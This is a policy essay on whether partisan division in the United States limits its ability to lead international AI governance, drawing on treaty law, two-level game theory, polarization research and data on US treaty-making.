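# Does domestic political division limit the United States' capacity to lead international AI governance?

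## What leading on AI governance requires, and the ways a country can be divided

International AI governance consists of the promises, rules and institutions through which states try to influence how others build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). No single treaty or agency covers the field. The United States has great influence over it because many of the largest AI companies are American, including most developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. He added that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms live outside the United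 States. An international rule that the US government rejects will therefore leave out much of the industry.

Americans disagree about how to govern AI, and some observers think this disagreement weakens the country abroad. Others think American leaders do not want the kind of international rules their critics have in mind.

### What there is to lead

Most of what states have agreed on AI so far is not legally binding. This includes the declarations signed at the AI summits that ministers and heads of government have attended since 2023, among them Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can compel a state to act. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, judges that no international institution has yet delivered substantial progress,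 and warns that the UN's practice of deciding by consensus pushes its texts toward the least that all members will accept.

Technical standards are a less visible instrument. They specify things like how to test or secure a model, and companies may follow them without any law because their customers ask for it. The US government has its own center for this work, originally called the US AI Safety Institute. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the government has renamed it twice, and the law firm expects Congress to ask how the center's mission has changed.

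The United States can set export rules without other countries' agreement. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American AI chips. Most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America were in the middle tier, subject to licenses and quotas, while embargoed countries faced a near-total ban (Okolo 2026, *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*). The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Even so, some governments adjusted to American pressure. Malaysia, for example, tightened its controls on chip smuggling to China.

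The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states separate from the European Union, drew up a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member states joined the negotiations, including the United States, which was also among the first to sign, as Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported. A state that signs declares its intention but is not bound until it ratifies. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Eunews. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

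### The three tasks of leadership

Leadership in governance means proposing rules, getting other states to accept them, and keeping one's own commitments. This definition does not depend on what the rules contain. A government that persuades forty others to adopt light, industry-friendly rules, and then follows them itself, leads just as much as one that persuades them to license every large model. Market power alone is not leadership in this sense, because a country can sell chips and models to most of the world without any buyer adopting its rules.

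Proposing a governance model is the easiest task. After publishing its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order calling for American AI technologies, standards and governance models to be "adopted worldwide". Okolo objects that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, which leaves other countries with little of an American model to adopt.

Gathering support is harder, and the United States competes with China for it. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN resolution on AI capacity-building.

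Keeping commitments takes the longest, because a government can propose a rule quickly but needs much more time to show that its successors will honor it. Domestic division also seems most likely to hurt here. The diffusion rule lasted about four months. Okolo argues that countries building up an AI sector need partnerships that last decades, with funding that survives elections.

### How the United States commits itself

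The United States can make an international commitment in several ways. In US law, "treaty" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: an international agreement that needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. An executive agreement also binds the country, but the president makes it without that vote. A political commitment, such as a summit declaration, has no legal force. The table draws on two Congressional Research Service guides, *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) and Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023).

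| Route | Who must agree | Legally binding | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Yes | In practice the president alone; the courts have never settled the question |
| Executive agreement authorized by Congress | The president, and both houses by ordinary legislation, often in advance | Yes | The authorizing law may set terms; where it is silent, presidents claim the power to leave alone |
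| Executive agreement under an earlier treaty | The president, within the terms of that treaty | Yes | The treaty, or the Senate's conditions on it, may set terms |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | The president |
| Political commitment | The president | No | The president |

Treaties make up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the World War II era, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress authorized most executive agreements in advance by statute, and it has mostly sought information about such agreements rather than restrictions on them. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* traces the reporting requirement to 1972.

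A president cannot simply go around Congress. Many treaties and executive agreements contain provisions that American courts will not enforce until Congress passes a law to implement them. An agreement that obliged private AI developers to open their models to inspectors would probably need such a law, whether it was a treaty or an executive agreement. Congress can also review political commitments, as it did when it required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not, for review. The Senate may attach conditions to a treaty, and the president cannot ratify it without accepting them.

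Treaties are hard for the United States to join but, in practice, easier to leave. The Senate approved the UN climate convention unanimously in 1992. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States was leaving it, without consulting the Senate, according to *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026). The president's memorandum described withdrawal as an end to participation or funding, which Just Security noted is not quite the same as formal notice. Presidents acting alone have made almost all US treaty withdrawals of the last 50 years, the law professor Curtis Bradley told E&E News (*Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*). Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disputes that they have the authority to do so. He proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving a treaty would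 require the approval of Congress or of two-thirds of the Senate, but no court has adopted it.

Returning may be just as easy. Nevitt and Patel think a later president could rely on the Senate's 1992 vote and rejoin the convention 90 days after filing the papers. A Senate vote thus makes a commitment harder to enter but does little to keep the country in it.

Congress can slow withdrawal from an international organization by requiring advance notice when it approves membership. The 1948 law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization requires a year's notice of withdrawal. Trump gave notice in 2020, and Biden cancelled it before the year was up. The requirement only delayed the exit, as the United States has since withdrawn.

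### Kinds of division

"Divided" can describe several different conditions, and they do not rise and fall together.

Divided government means that the president's party does not control both houses of Congress. Republicans won the presidency and the Senate in 2024 and kept the House (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*), so they have controlled all three since January 2025. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, with Trump still president. WilmerHale's mid-November count gave them 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44. The Democratic majority can write an AI safety law, but needs some Republican senators and the president's signature to enact it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, still considers a strong law much more likely than before the election. The new majorities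 can also investigate without the president's signature, and WilmerHale expects them to press the Commerce Department on its approvals of chip sales to China.

Polarization concerns parties and voters, and it takes two forms. Preference polarization means that the two parties' policy positions move further apart. On AI, the gap varies by issue. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes members of both parties who want AI systems to be impartial but disagree over the Trump administration's "anti-woke" approach. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that by September 2026 lawmakers from both parties were floating proposals on the danger of losing control of frontier models. Affective polarization means that supporters of each party increasingly dislike those of the other. It could affect AI policy if, for example,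 voters who favored a safety-testing rule turned against it on learning that the other party had written it. Voters can also dislike the other party's supporters and still want much the same regulation as they do.

Parties also split internally. In the summer of 2025, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn struck a deal with fellow Republican Ted Cruz over a moratorium on state AI laws, then abandoned it in less than a day (Transformer, *Who really won the moratorium fight?*). The Senate vote that ended the ten-year moratorium was 99 to 1 (ML Strategies, 2026). Democrats are divided between a populist line against technology billionaires and data centers and one friendlier to innovation, which Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a major split.

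An administration can also be divided internally. Transformer reported in 2026 that the Commerce Department and the White House appeared to be feuding over new export rules for AI chips. For a foreign government that wants to buy those chips, such a dispute may matter more than anything Congress does.

Finally, the federal government and the states are divided over AI regulation. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at preemption, which means overriding state laws with federal law or policy. According to JD Supra, many in the field regard California's AI law, SB 53, as a de facto standard. A foreign regulator looking for an American model might well copy California's law.

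Party control can be a misleading measure of division. The moratorium failed by a nearly unanimous vote while one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

### Capacity or willingness

A government's capacity to lead is its ability to do so if it chooses, which is separate from its willingness to make that choice. A country may fail to lead because it lacks either one, and outside observers cannot always tell which.

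Division could reduce the United States' capacity to lead in three ways. It may stop the country from passing a law or ratifying a treaty (blockage). This narrows what political scientists call the win-set, the range of international deals that a negotiator's home institutions would approve. A new president or Congress may undo what the last one promised (reversal). Other states, expecting blockage or reversal, may discount American promises from the start (foreign doubt).

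Chivvis (2023) argues in *Washington's Domestic Drama Is Threatening Its Global Leadership* that domestic division limits the United States' capacity to lead. In May 2023 a standoff over the federal debt limit forced Biden to cancel visits to Papua New Guinea and Australia, part of a trip meant to build a coalition in Asia. Chivvis argued that American diplomats would struggle to persuade other countries that Washington could keep its word "beyond one election cycle", and that those countries would hedge between the United States and its rivals. The argument predates most AI diplomacy, and a cancelled trip is weak evidence for a claim about lasting credibility. Still, doubts about American commitments would apply to AI as much as to anything else, and Nevitt and Patel draw the same lesson from the repeated American exits from climate agreements.

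The United States' interests may make it unwilling to lead on international AI governance. Chatham House argues that the country has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, since it hosts that industry and can regulate it at home whenever it likes. Competition with China adds to the reluctance, because each government fears that restraint would give the other a decisive advantage. The reluctance is also not limited to one party. Chatham House observes that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also emphasized innovation and investment and imposed few binding constraints on developers. If this argument is right, the United States would behave in much the same way even if it were politically united.

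The Trump administration rejects the premise that it has failed to lead. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi, arguing that AI adoption cannot lead to a better future under bureaucracies and centralized control. He also said that policy focused on safety and speculative risks protects incumbents and keeps developing countries from taking a full part in the AI economy. The administration also objects on security grounds to global organizations setting standards that Russia and China can shape, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). It offers other countries American technology instead, along with export financing, technical volunteers and an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). On this view, the United States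 leads by resisting global AI bodies, because doing so spares other countries a bad system and gives them the means to run their own.

The three tasks give a way to assess this position. The administration does propose something and seeks partners, but it is less clear whether those partners accept any rules. Kratsios said that the United States wanted to lead an AI ecosystem without "imposing global standards", which seems at odds with an order to have American standards adopted worldwide. A US official named Klein, quoted by MeriTalk, offered a way to reconcile the two: American products are developed under sector-by-sector rules, and allies who import them may come to regulate in a similar way. Evidence for that prediction would have to come from the laws that importing countries pass, not from sales figures.

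For the two years from January 2025, unwillingness looks like a better explanation than incapacity for why Washington stayed out of global rule-making. Trump's party held both houses, so he did not face a hostile Congress that could block an AI agreement he wanted to sign. Over a longer period, the two explanations are harder to separate. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention under Biden, and within months it had a president whose officials reject global governance altogether. Each president did as he wished, but even a president who wants to lead cannot make promises on a successor's behalf, and foreign governments have to consider that when deciding whether to rely on an American promise.

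## What theory predicts about a divided negotiator

A president who negotiates abroad needs two agreements, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who can stop the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. At the international level, governments bargain toward a tentative text. At the domestic level, those who can block it decide whether to accept it. Putnam called this second step ratification, a term he used loosely to cover a Senate vote but also the consent of a ministry, or of labor unions that could wreck an austerity program by refusing to cooperate. For an AI agreement, it might include the consent of the companies whose models inspectors would need to examine.

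Both countries have to approve the same text, so each can only accept or reject it. Governments can agree only on deals that fall within both win-sets, the sets of deals each country would approve domestically. In practice, negotiation and ratification are not separate steps. Negotiators who expect a rejection at home may drop a deal before anyone votes on it, so a count of failed votes would miss it.

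### An invented example

Suppose the United States and several partner countries are negotiating over how many days of government testing a frontier model must undergo before release. The partners would accept anything from 40 to 90 days, and the president anything from 20 to 70. They can therefore agree on any number from 40 to 70.

A senator whose vote decides whether the treaty passes can narrow or eliminate the range of possible agreements. If this senator would accept 0 to 50 days, only 40 to 50 days is acceptable to everyone. If the senator would accept no more than 30, no agreement is acceptable to everyone, and the talks fail even though the president and the partners had plenty of room to agree.

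The senator can also be useful to the president. Suppose the president prefers shorter tests, the partners prefer longer ones, and they usually split the difference. Without the senator, they would settle on 55 days. With a senator who refuses anything above 50, they would settle on 45, which the president likes better. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede may get better terms, at the risk of getting no deal. Putnam recounts that the Secretary of State used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, repeatedly warning the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable.

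The advantage depends on what the senator wants. A president who wanted longer tests than the partners did would gain nothing from a senator who wanted shorter ones, because the senator would strengthen the partners' bargaining position. A divided Senate might therefore help a president who wants light international rules for AI and hurt one who wants strict rules.

It also depends on what the partners believe. They cannot see the senator's limit, and they know that the president has a reason to understate it. Ideally, the president would convince them that 45 days is certain to pass and 55 is certain to fail. Jimmy Carter did something similar before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. He sent Senator Robert Byrd ahead to explain the politics of oil prices, and persuaded the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that ending American price controls immediately was impossible but that ending them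 by 1981 was feasible. The partners can bluff too, and may get a better offer by pretending to doubt that the president can deliver.

What the president would accept matters as much as what the senator would. If the president would accept no more than 20 days, there is no deal with the partners, even if the Senate would accept more. Putnam's example is the Treaty of Versailles, which the United States never ratified. He cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the Senate and the public favored the treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France would have accepted those reservations. Woodrow Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." On this account, the president turned down a deal that the Senate would have passed, although Americans often remember the Senate as responsible.

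Putnam draws a related distinction between voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its promise but chooses not to, and involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep its promise but cannot get approval at home. These correspond closely to unwillingness and incapacity. Putnam warns that outsiders may struggle to tell them apart, since a government that has changed its mind has an incentive to blame its legislature.

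### The fourteen senators who matter

A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate vote, which is 67 votes if all 100 senators take part, so 34 can block it. A party with 53 seats needs 14 votes from other senators even if all its own members vote yes. The Democrats' 55 seats after the 2026 election would still leave them 12 short.

The vote threshold determines how much polarization matters. In the testing treaty example, suppose all 53 senators from the president's party would accept up to 70 days, while all 47 from the other party would accept no more than 30. Under a simple-majority rule, every deal from 40 to 70 days would pass. Under the two-thirds rule, none would, because the treaty would need 14 votes from the other party. If 14 of its senators would accept up to 50 days, deals from 40 to 50 days could pass. A treaty's chances can therefore depend less on the average distance between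 the parties than on whether about 14 members of the opposing party would break with the rest.

Affective polarization could deprive the treaty of those 14 votes even if the senators thought 45 days was reasonable, because their voters would punish them for giving the president a success.

Congress can enlarge the win-set by changing its procedures. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. A 1974 trade law then guaranteed that Congress would vote on future trade deals without amendments. This made American promises on trade more believable without anyone having to change their opinion of free trade.

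Some kinds of division make agreement easier. Putnam imagines two possible deals, A and B, and a country where 45 percent would accept only A, 45 percent would accept only B, and 10 percent would accept either. Each deal has 55 percent support, which is enough under majority rule, so the negotiator can accept whichever one foreign negotiators prefer. If 90 percent would accept only A, the negotiator could accept only A. But with 55 percent support, both deals would fail under the Senate's two-thirds rule, so this benefit of division is more likely to appear in executive agreements than in treaties.

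The Bonn summit shows how a divided government can still make and keep an international commitment. Some of Carter's economic officials wanted to lift oil price controls, but his political aides and many members of Congress did not. Those officials invited foreign governments to press the United States harder. Carter promised at Bonn to decontrol prices, and in April 1979 he began doing so by administrative action. Germany and Japan had similar internal disputes, and there too a minority faction used foreign pressure to win an argument it had been losing. Putnam thinks none of these governments would have changed policy as far or as quickly without the summit.

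In Putnam's theory, the less a country loses when talks fail, the fewer deals its people will accept, whether or not its parties are divided. He expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. This fits Chatham House's point that the United States can regulate its AI industry without an international agreement. A narrow win-set on AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence of division.

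### Blockage, reversal and foreign doubt

Putnam wrote about negotiators in general, and Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist at Stanford, applied similar reasoning to American polarization in a 2017 article, *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy*. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, Schultz argues that polarization makes risky initiatives such as treaties harder to pursue, because they lack bipartisan support (blockage), and commitments harder to make, because policy swings when a new party takes office (reversal). He also argues that the parties cannot agree on the lessons of past failures and that foreign powers can exploit the divide.

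The political scientist Rachel Myrick argues in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (2022) that allies may expect the United States to keep its existing promises but still hesitate to make new agreements with it. They may doubt that Congress will ratify a treaty, a reasonable worry given that delays and failures have become more common as Congress has polarized. They may also think an agreement is not worth setting up if the next president is likely to abandon it. Myrick then tested the effect of such perceptions on British adults.

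Her distinction between old and new commitments matters for AI because most of the agreements that states might make on it do not exist yet. States find it much harder to create an agreement than to maintain one, so doubt does more damage where little has been agreed. The American alliance with Britain, by contrast, has decades of habit and shared institutions behind it.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how the three pathways can reinforce one another. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, recalls that Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal they made with Barack Obama. Obama's administration concluded the deal without bipartisan support, and Donald Trump withdrew from it. Myrick sees a wider pattern, in which presidents who cannot get two-thirds of the Senate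 turn to executive agreements and non-binding commitments. These are easier to leave, so blockage makes reversal more likely.

In a 2020 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a former American diplomat recalled that an Iranian counterpart asked during the talks why he should believe the deal would survive a change of administration. The diplomat answered "with less than total conviction". He published the story after the United States had withdrawn, so hindsight may have sharpened it. Iran still signed, so doubt did not prevent this agreement, though it may have affected the terms.

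Friedman (2024) disputes the premise that the parties have been abandoning long-standing commitments that both used to support. He attributes their divisions to new issues on a wider foreign policy agenda. If he is right, foreign governments have less reason to worry about American promises in general. That is little reassurance on AI, a very new issue with no long-standing bipartisan commitments.

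### The arithmetic of reversal

A simple formula shows how quickly the risk of reversal adds up. Let q be the chance that an election changes the ruling party, and r the chance that the new party revokes the commitment. The commitment ends at a given election only if both things happen, which has probability qr. The chance that it survives n elections is

survival = (1 − qr)^n

Suppose q is 0.5, so each presidential election is a coin toss. If the parties disagree sharply and r is 0.8, the commitment has a 60 percent chance of surviving one election and a 36 percent chance of surviving two. If they mostly agree and r is 0.2, the chances are 90 and 81 percent. The chance of surviving five elections, or twenty years, is about 8 percent if the parties disagree sharply and 59 percent if they mostly agree.

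In this calculation, polarization makes promises less durable by raising r. If r were zero, a promise would last however often power changed hands, so close elections do no harm by themselves. The value of r can differ from one issue to the next. It might be low for an agreement to share information about AI-assisted cyberattacks and high for one that gave foreign inspectors access to American laboratories.

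The formula is exact only if elections are independent and q and r stay constant, and neither condition is likely to hold. If the party that made the promise would never revoke it, only the other party's victories threaten it, and the chance of surviving two elections in the polarized case rises from 36 to 40 percent. Agencies and companies may also adapt to an agreement and defend it, which would lower r over time. A successor might revoke a commitment and a later president restore it, as the United States has done with climate agreements. The formula treats that commitment as ended once it is revoked, and a partner who lived through the gap might see it the same way.

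The same numbers can explain why a country would refuse to cooperate. Suppose that a partner country must spend 10 units to build a testing institute that fits the American system, and that it gains 5 units in each of three presidential terms if the arrangement is still in force. When r is 0.2, it can expect to gain 5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 13.6 units, and should build the institute. When r is 0.8, it can expect only 5 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36), or 9.8 units, and should not. In the second case, the agreement is never made, though no American president has broken a promise and no senator has voted against anything. This is why Myrick considers lost future cooperation so hard to observe. A small payment from the United States would be enough to change the partner's mind, which fits Putnam's prediction that doubt about ratification leads the other side to ask for more.

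### What formal models add

The testing example and the survival formula both take the proposed agreement as given, but governments that foresee an election may write a different one. Economists and political scientists have studied this mostly in environmental treaties, where every country benefits from the others' restraint but would rather not restrain itself.

Perrings, Hechter and Mamada (2021), in *National polarization and international agreements*, modeled how polarization affects a country's compliance with environmental agreements. They treated the network of agreements as a complex adaptive system, in which patterns emerge from countries' separate responses to changing conditions, without coordination. According to Spycher's summary in *Elections and Political Polarisation* (2024), they found that polarization between parties weakens a country's commitment to its agreements, but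 less so if stakeholders penalize parties for taking extreme positions. In AI policy, companies that need stable rules might impose such penalties, or they might back whichever party offers the lightest rules.

Spycher's own model covers two countries and has four stages. The government of the first country negotiates a treaty to cut emissions. It then faces an election, whose outcome depends partly on how well the treaty serves the median voter, whose views are in the middle of the electorate. The winner decides whether to ratify the treaty. Finally, both countries choose their emissions, and if either has failed to ratify, each sets the level that is best for itself. The first country has a "green" party that cares more about the environment than the median voter does and a "brown" party that cares less. Polarization is the distance between each party and the median voter.

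A government in this position can write a consensus treaty, which either party would ratify, or a differentiation treaty, which only one party would ratify and which gives voters a clear choice. A green party will ratify most treaties that a brown government negotiates, because it prefers a weak treaty to none, but a brown party will ratify a green government's treaty only when polarization is low. As polarization rises, a green government comes under pressure to weaken its proposals, while a brown government can mostly propose what it likes.

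If the same holds for AI, polarization would restrain an administration that wants strict international rules more than one that wants light rules. The United States could then join many modest declarations and few demanding agreements, even if the two parties spent equal time in power. Spycher also finds that electoral pressure has a benefit, because it often pulls treaties toward what the median voter wants.

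Other models give less clear-cut results. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, which Spycher reviews, governments sign treaties with penalties too weak to ensure compliance because a weak treaty can help them win the next election. In a model of Paris-style climate pledges, Melnick and a co-author find that if parties care only about winning, the anti-environmental party may carry out the more ambitious pledges. The predictions depend on assumptions about what politicians want.

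None of these models was built for AI, and they fit it imperfectly. Testing that prevents a dangerous AI system from escaping control would benefit every country, much as lower emissions do. But governments also see AI as a source of military and commercial advantage, so each may fear that restraint would put it behind a rival. A model that included this fear would probably yield fewer agreements at every level of polarization.

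### The case for a legislature that can refuse

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures make international promises more believable. In her view, even rancorous disputes between a president and a legislature can help, as long as the legislature has an established, formal role in the process.

She reasons that most agreements need money, laws or administrative work after they are signed, and that in a democracy the legislature is usually involved in all of these. A president who has kept Congress out of the negotiations may find that Congress will not carry out the result. If legislators take part early, foreign governments learn in advance what the legislature will support.

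According to Alm and Burkhart's review of *Democratic Commitments*, Martin found that presidents could not escape congressional influence by choosing executive agreements over treaties. Martin also found that attempts to use American food aid for long-term commitments failed when Congress did not support them. Denmark's parliament takes part early in decisions about European Union policy, and Denmark has a strong record of putting those policies into effect. The reviewers admired the case histories but thought the book explained its statistics poorly. They also noted that it had no environmental cases, which makes it hard to extend to agreements like the Kyoto climate treaty. The book predates AI diplomacy by two decades, and an AI agreement would probably resemble Kyoto more than food aid.

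Approval by a legislature is informative only if the legislature sometimes refuses for good reasons. Suppose a foreign government thinks an American promise has a 50 percent chance of lasting, and Congress approves 90 percent of the promises that would last and 30 percent of those that would not. After a yes vote, the foreign government should raise its estimate to 75 percent. If members vote purely by party, however, Congress approves everything when the president's party is in control and nothing when it is not. A yes vote then shows only that the president's party controls Congress, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

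Opposition strengthens a promise when the opponents are willing to support a good enough deal, and weakens it when they would reject any deal from that president. This distinction may reconcile Martin with Schultz, and Myrick reads the Iran negotiations this way. In theory, a skeptical Congress should have helped Obama extract concessions. Cotton instead told the Iranians in his letter that concessions would gain them nothing lasting.

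Myrick extends this argument to what she calls the democratic advantage, the tendency of democracies to have stable foreign policies, send believable signals to adversaries and keep their promises to allies. She attributes it to voters, legislatures and courts holding leaders to account, and argues that extreme polarization weakens those constraints. A president whose supporters will approve of almost anything has little to fear from breaking an international promise. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to judge a president's response to an imagined crisis, telling half that the president was Kamala Harris and half that it was Trump. People tended to approve of the response when the president was from their own party and disapprove of the same response when the president was from the other party.

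That can be true alongside the blockage argument, in which presidents face too much constraint, because treaties are harder to enter than to leave. Polarization makes entering them even harder, since fewer senators will vote for a treaty backed by the other party's president, and makes leaving them easier, since a divided Congress cannot organize to object. Friedrichs and Tama (2022), in *Polarization and US foreign policy*, report research suggesting that Senate approval of international agreements is becoming harder to get, and that Congress is losing influence while presidents gain it. They also report that Democrats and Republicans still vote together on foreign policy surprisingly often, so both effects probably vary by issue.

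Weak constraint on a president could also reduce the capacity to lead more gradually. International AI governance needs government scientists who can test models and diplomats who understand the results. A president who faces no pressure from Congress to keep these people can dismiss them quickly, and a successor who wanted to lead would need years to replace them.

### What to look for in AI policy

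These arguments would be of little use if every outcome fitted all of them. For AI, they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blockage | Presidents seek AI agreements that need Congress, and these stall; agreements that the president can make alone go ahead | Presidents avoid even the agreements that they could make alone |
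| Reversal | US commitments on AI change soon after the White House changes party, mainly where the parties disagree | Commitments survive a change of party, or presidents abandon their own |
| Foreign doubt | Partners hold back, ask for more or hedge with other countries, even when the sitting president is keen | Partners join US-led efforts as readily as those led by countries with steadier policies |
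| Unwillingness | Presidents decline AI agreements even when their party controls Congress and no vote is needed | Presidents pursue an agreement and cannot get it approved |

Non-binding declarations are the most useful cases for telling whether a president was blocked by Congress or didn't want to act. A president can sign one without anyone's consent, so opposition in Congress cannot explain a refusal. We can learn much less from the absence of a treaty. The president may not have wanted one, or may have wanted one but never proposed it because 34 senators were sure to vote no. Memoirs and negotiating drafts could show which was true, but they usually appear years later.

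Reversal is harder to separate from unwillingness, because each president who reverses a commitment chooses to do so. Only a comparison across administrations can distinguish the two. If presidents of both parties avoid binding rules on AI, the country's interests are the likelier explanation, but if one party's presidents make commitments and the other's cancel them, reversal is the likelier one.

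Divided government will not provide a clean test when it returns in January 2027, because Congress cannot make a president sign an international agreement. If the United States makes no AI agreement in the following two years, the cause could be the president's own veto, as it was with Wilson.

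## The record of US treaties and withdrawals since 1945

Presidents replaced most treaties with executive agreements well before the parties polarized. Goldsmith (2024), in *The Decline of Congress in the Conduct of Foreign Relations*, counted both from 1789 to 2016. Treaties made up 36 percent of the total between 1889 and 1939, but less than 6 percent between 1939 and 1989, a period that includes some of the least partisan decades in the history of Congress. The share was still about 6 percent from 1989 to 2016, when the United States concluded 388 treaties and 6,172 executive agreements.

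More recently, presidents have begun sending fewer treaties to the Senate. The table totals Goldsmith's figures for each two-year Congress.

| Years | Presidents | Treaties sent to the Senate | Average per Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2000 | George H. W. Bush, Clinton | 249 | 41.5 |
| 2001–2008 | George W. Bush | 96 | 24 |
| 2009–2016 | Obama | 38 | 9.5 |
| 2017–2022 | Trump, then Biden | 10 | 3.3 |

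Goldsmith's chart does not label what it counts, but its total for Obama matches the 38 treaties he submitted according to *The Death of Article II Treaties?* by Hathaway and co-authors. That paper puts George W. Bush's total at well over 100, probably because one Senate document can contain several treaties. The Senate also approved fewer treaties, averaging just over 15 a year between 1930 and 1999 but approving only 15 of Obama's during his eight years in office.

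In *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump*, Bromund (2019) defended the president's record by noting that the Senate approved six treaties in Trump's first two years, one fewer than in Obama's last two. But Trump had by then sent the Senate only one treaty, an amendment to a fisheries agreement. Obama had probably submitted the six, since Hathaway and co-authors count six of his treaties that the Senate approved after he left office. This is some evidence of continuity between the parties on uncontroversial treaties.

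Trump submitted five treaties to the Senate in his first term, according to Just Security's *Reengaging on Treaties and Other International Agreements (Part I)*. He may have submitted none so far in his second. As of August 2026, the newest entry on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page was an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on criminal investigations, dated six days before that term began. However, the list is incomplete, as it omits the treaty that admitted Finland and Sweden to NATO, which the Senate approved 95–1 in 2022.

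### How much polarization explains

Jeffrey Peake, a political scientist at Clemson University, makes the fullest case that polarization caused the decline in *Dysfunctional Diplomacy* (2023). He examined about 1,000 treaties and more than 3,000 executive agreements from 1949 to 2020, including how many treaties presidents sent to each Senate, how long the Foreign Relations Committee took over them, and which ones stalled. He concluded that partisanship had made the treaty process unworkable. A treaty on AI would probably be multilateral, and Pop-Lazić's review, *Consequences of Party Polarisation in the US Congress on US Diplomacy* (2023), reports that multilateral treaties were even less likely than others to win approval.

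In *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), Kelley and Pevehouse followed 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, and the country ratified about three quarters of the 352. The Senate took nearly 40 percent longer when the committee chair was markedly more conservative. But presidents with more allies in Congress were slower to submit treaties. When the president's party held 50 percent of the seats in Congress rather than 35, the predicted wait was nearly three years longer. Divided government made no significant difference.

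Their explanation is that treaties compete with domestic laws for the Senate's time. A president with a friendly Congress would rather spend that time on something like health care, which wins votes. "Treaties don't have a constituency," a State Department official told them. President Clinton sent the Law of the Sea convention to the Senate in 1994. More than two-thirds of senators have at times supported it, yet the Senate had still not approved it two decades later. Treaties that required new domestic legislation took about 40 percent longer to pass the Senate. An agreement to inspect AI laboratories could therefore stall even under a president whose party controlled Congress. But the study's statistical models stop in 2008, so they cannot explain the very low numbers since.

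The president's party also matters. George W. Bush and Obama each signed a treaty with Russia limiting nuclear weapons. The Senate approved Bush's 95–0 in 2003 and Obama's, New START, 71–26 in 2010, with only 13 Republicans in favor. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) attributes those Republican votes partly to timing, because Obama waited until after the midterm elections. *The Ratification Premium*, which compares the same two treaties, argues that Democratic presidents can still get arms control approved but must offer skeptics more in return, a difference that a count of approvals would not show.

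Other changes happened while the parties were moving apart. In *An Empirical Look at US Treaty Practice* (2014), Buys links the rise and fall in treaty-making to world events, including the burst of cooperation after the Cold War. Hathaway and co-authors add that the United States may be running out of countries with which it still needs a tax or extradition treaty. But they note that presidents kept making many executive agreements, which would be odd if there were simply less diplomacy to do.

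The hardest problem for all these studies is that presidents hold back treaties they expect the Senate to reject. In 1995, when Clinton wanted to submit the Convention on the Rights of the Child, Foreign Relations Committee chair Jesse Helms and 26 cosponsors introduced a resolution urging him not to, and he never did. Approval rates therefore make the Senate look more cooperative than it is, while a low number of submissions may only reflect a president's lack of interest. Polarization probably explains part of the drop since 2008, especially for contested multilateral treaties, but nobody has measured how much.

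### What presidents use instead

Goldsmith estimates that about 85 percent of binding US agreements now rest on authority Congress gave the president in advance, and about 8 percent on the president's power alone.

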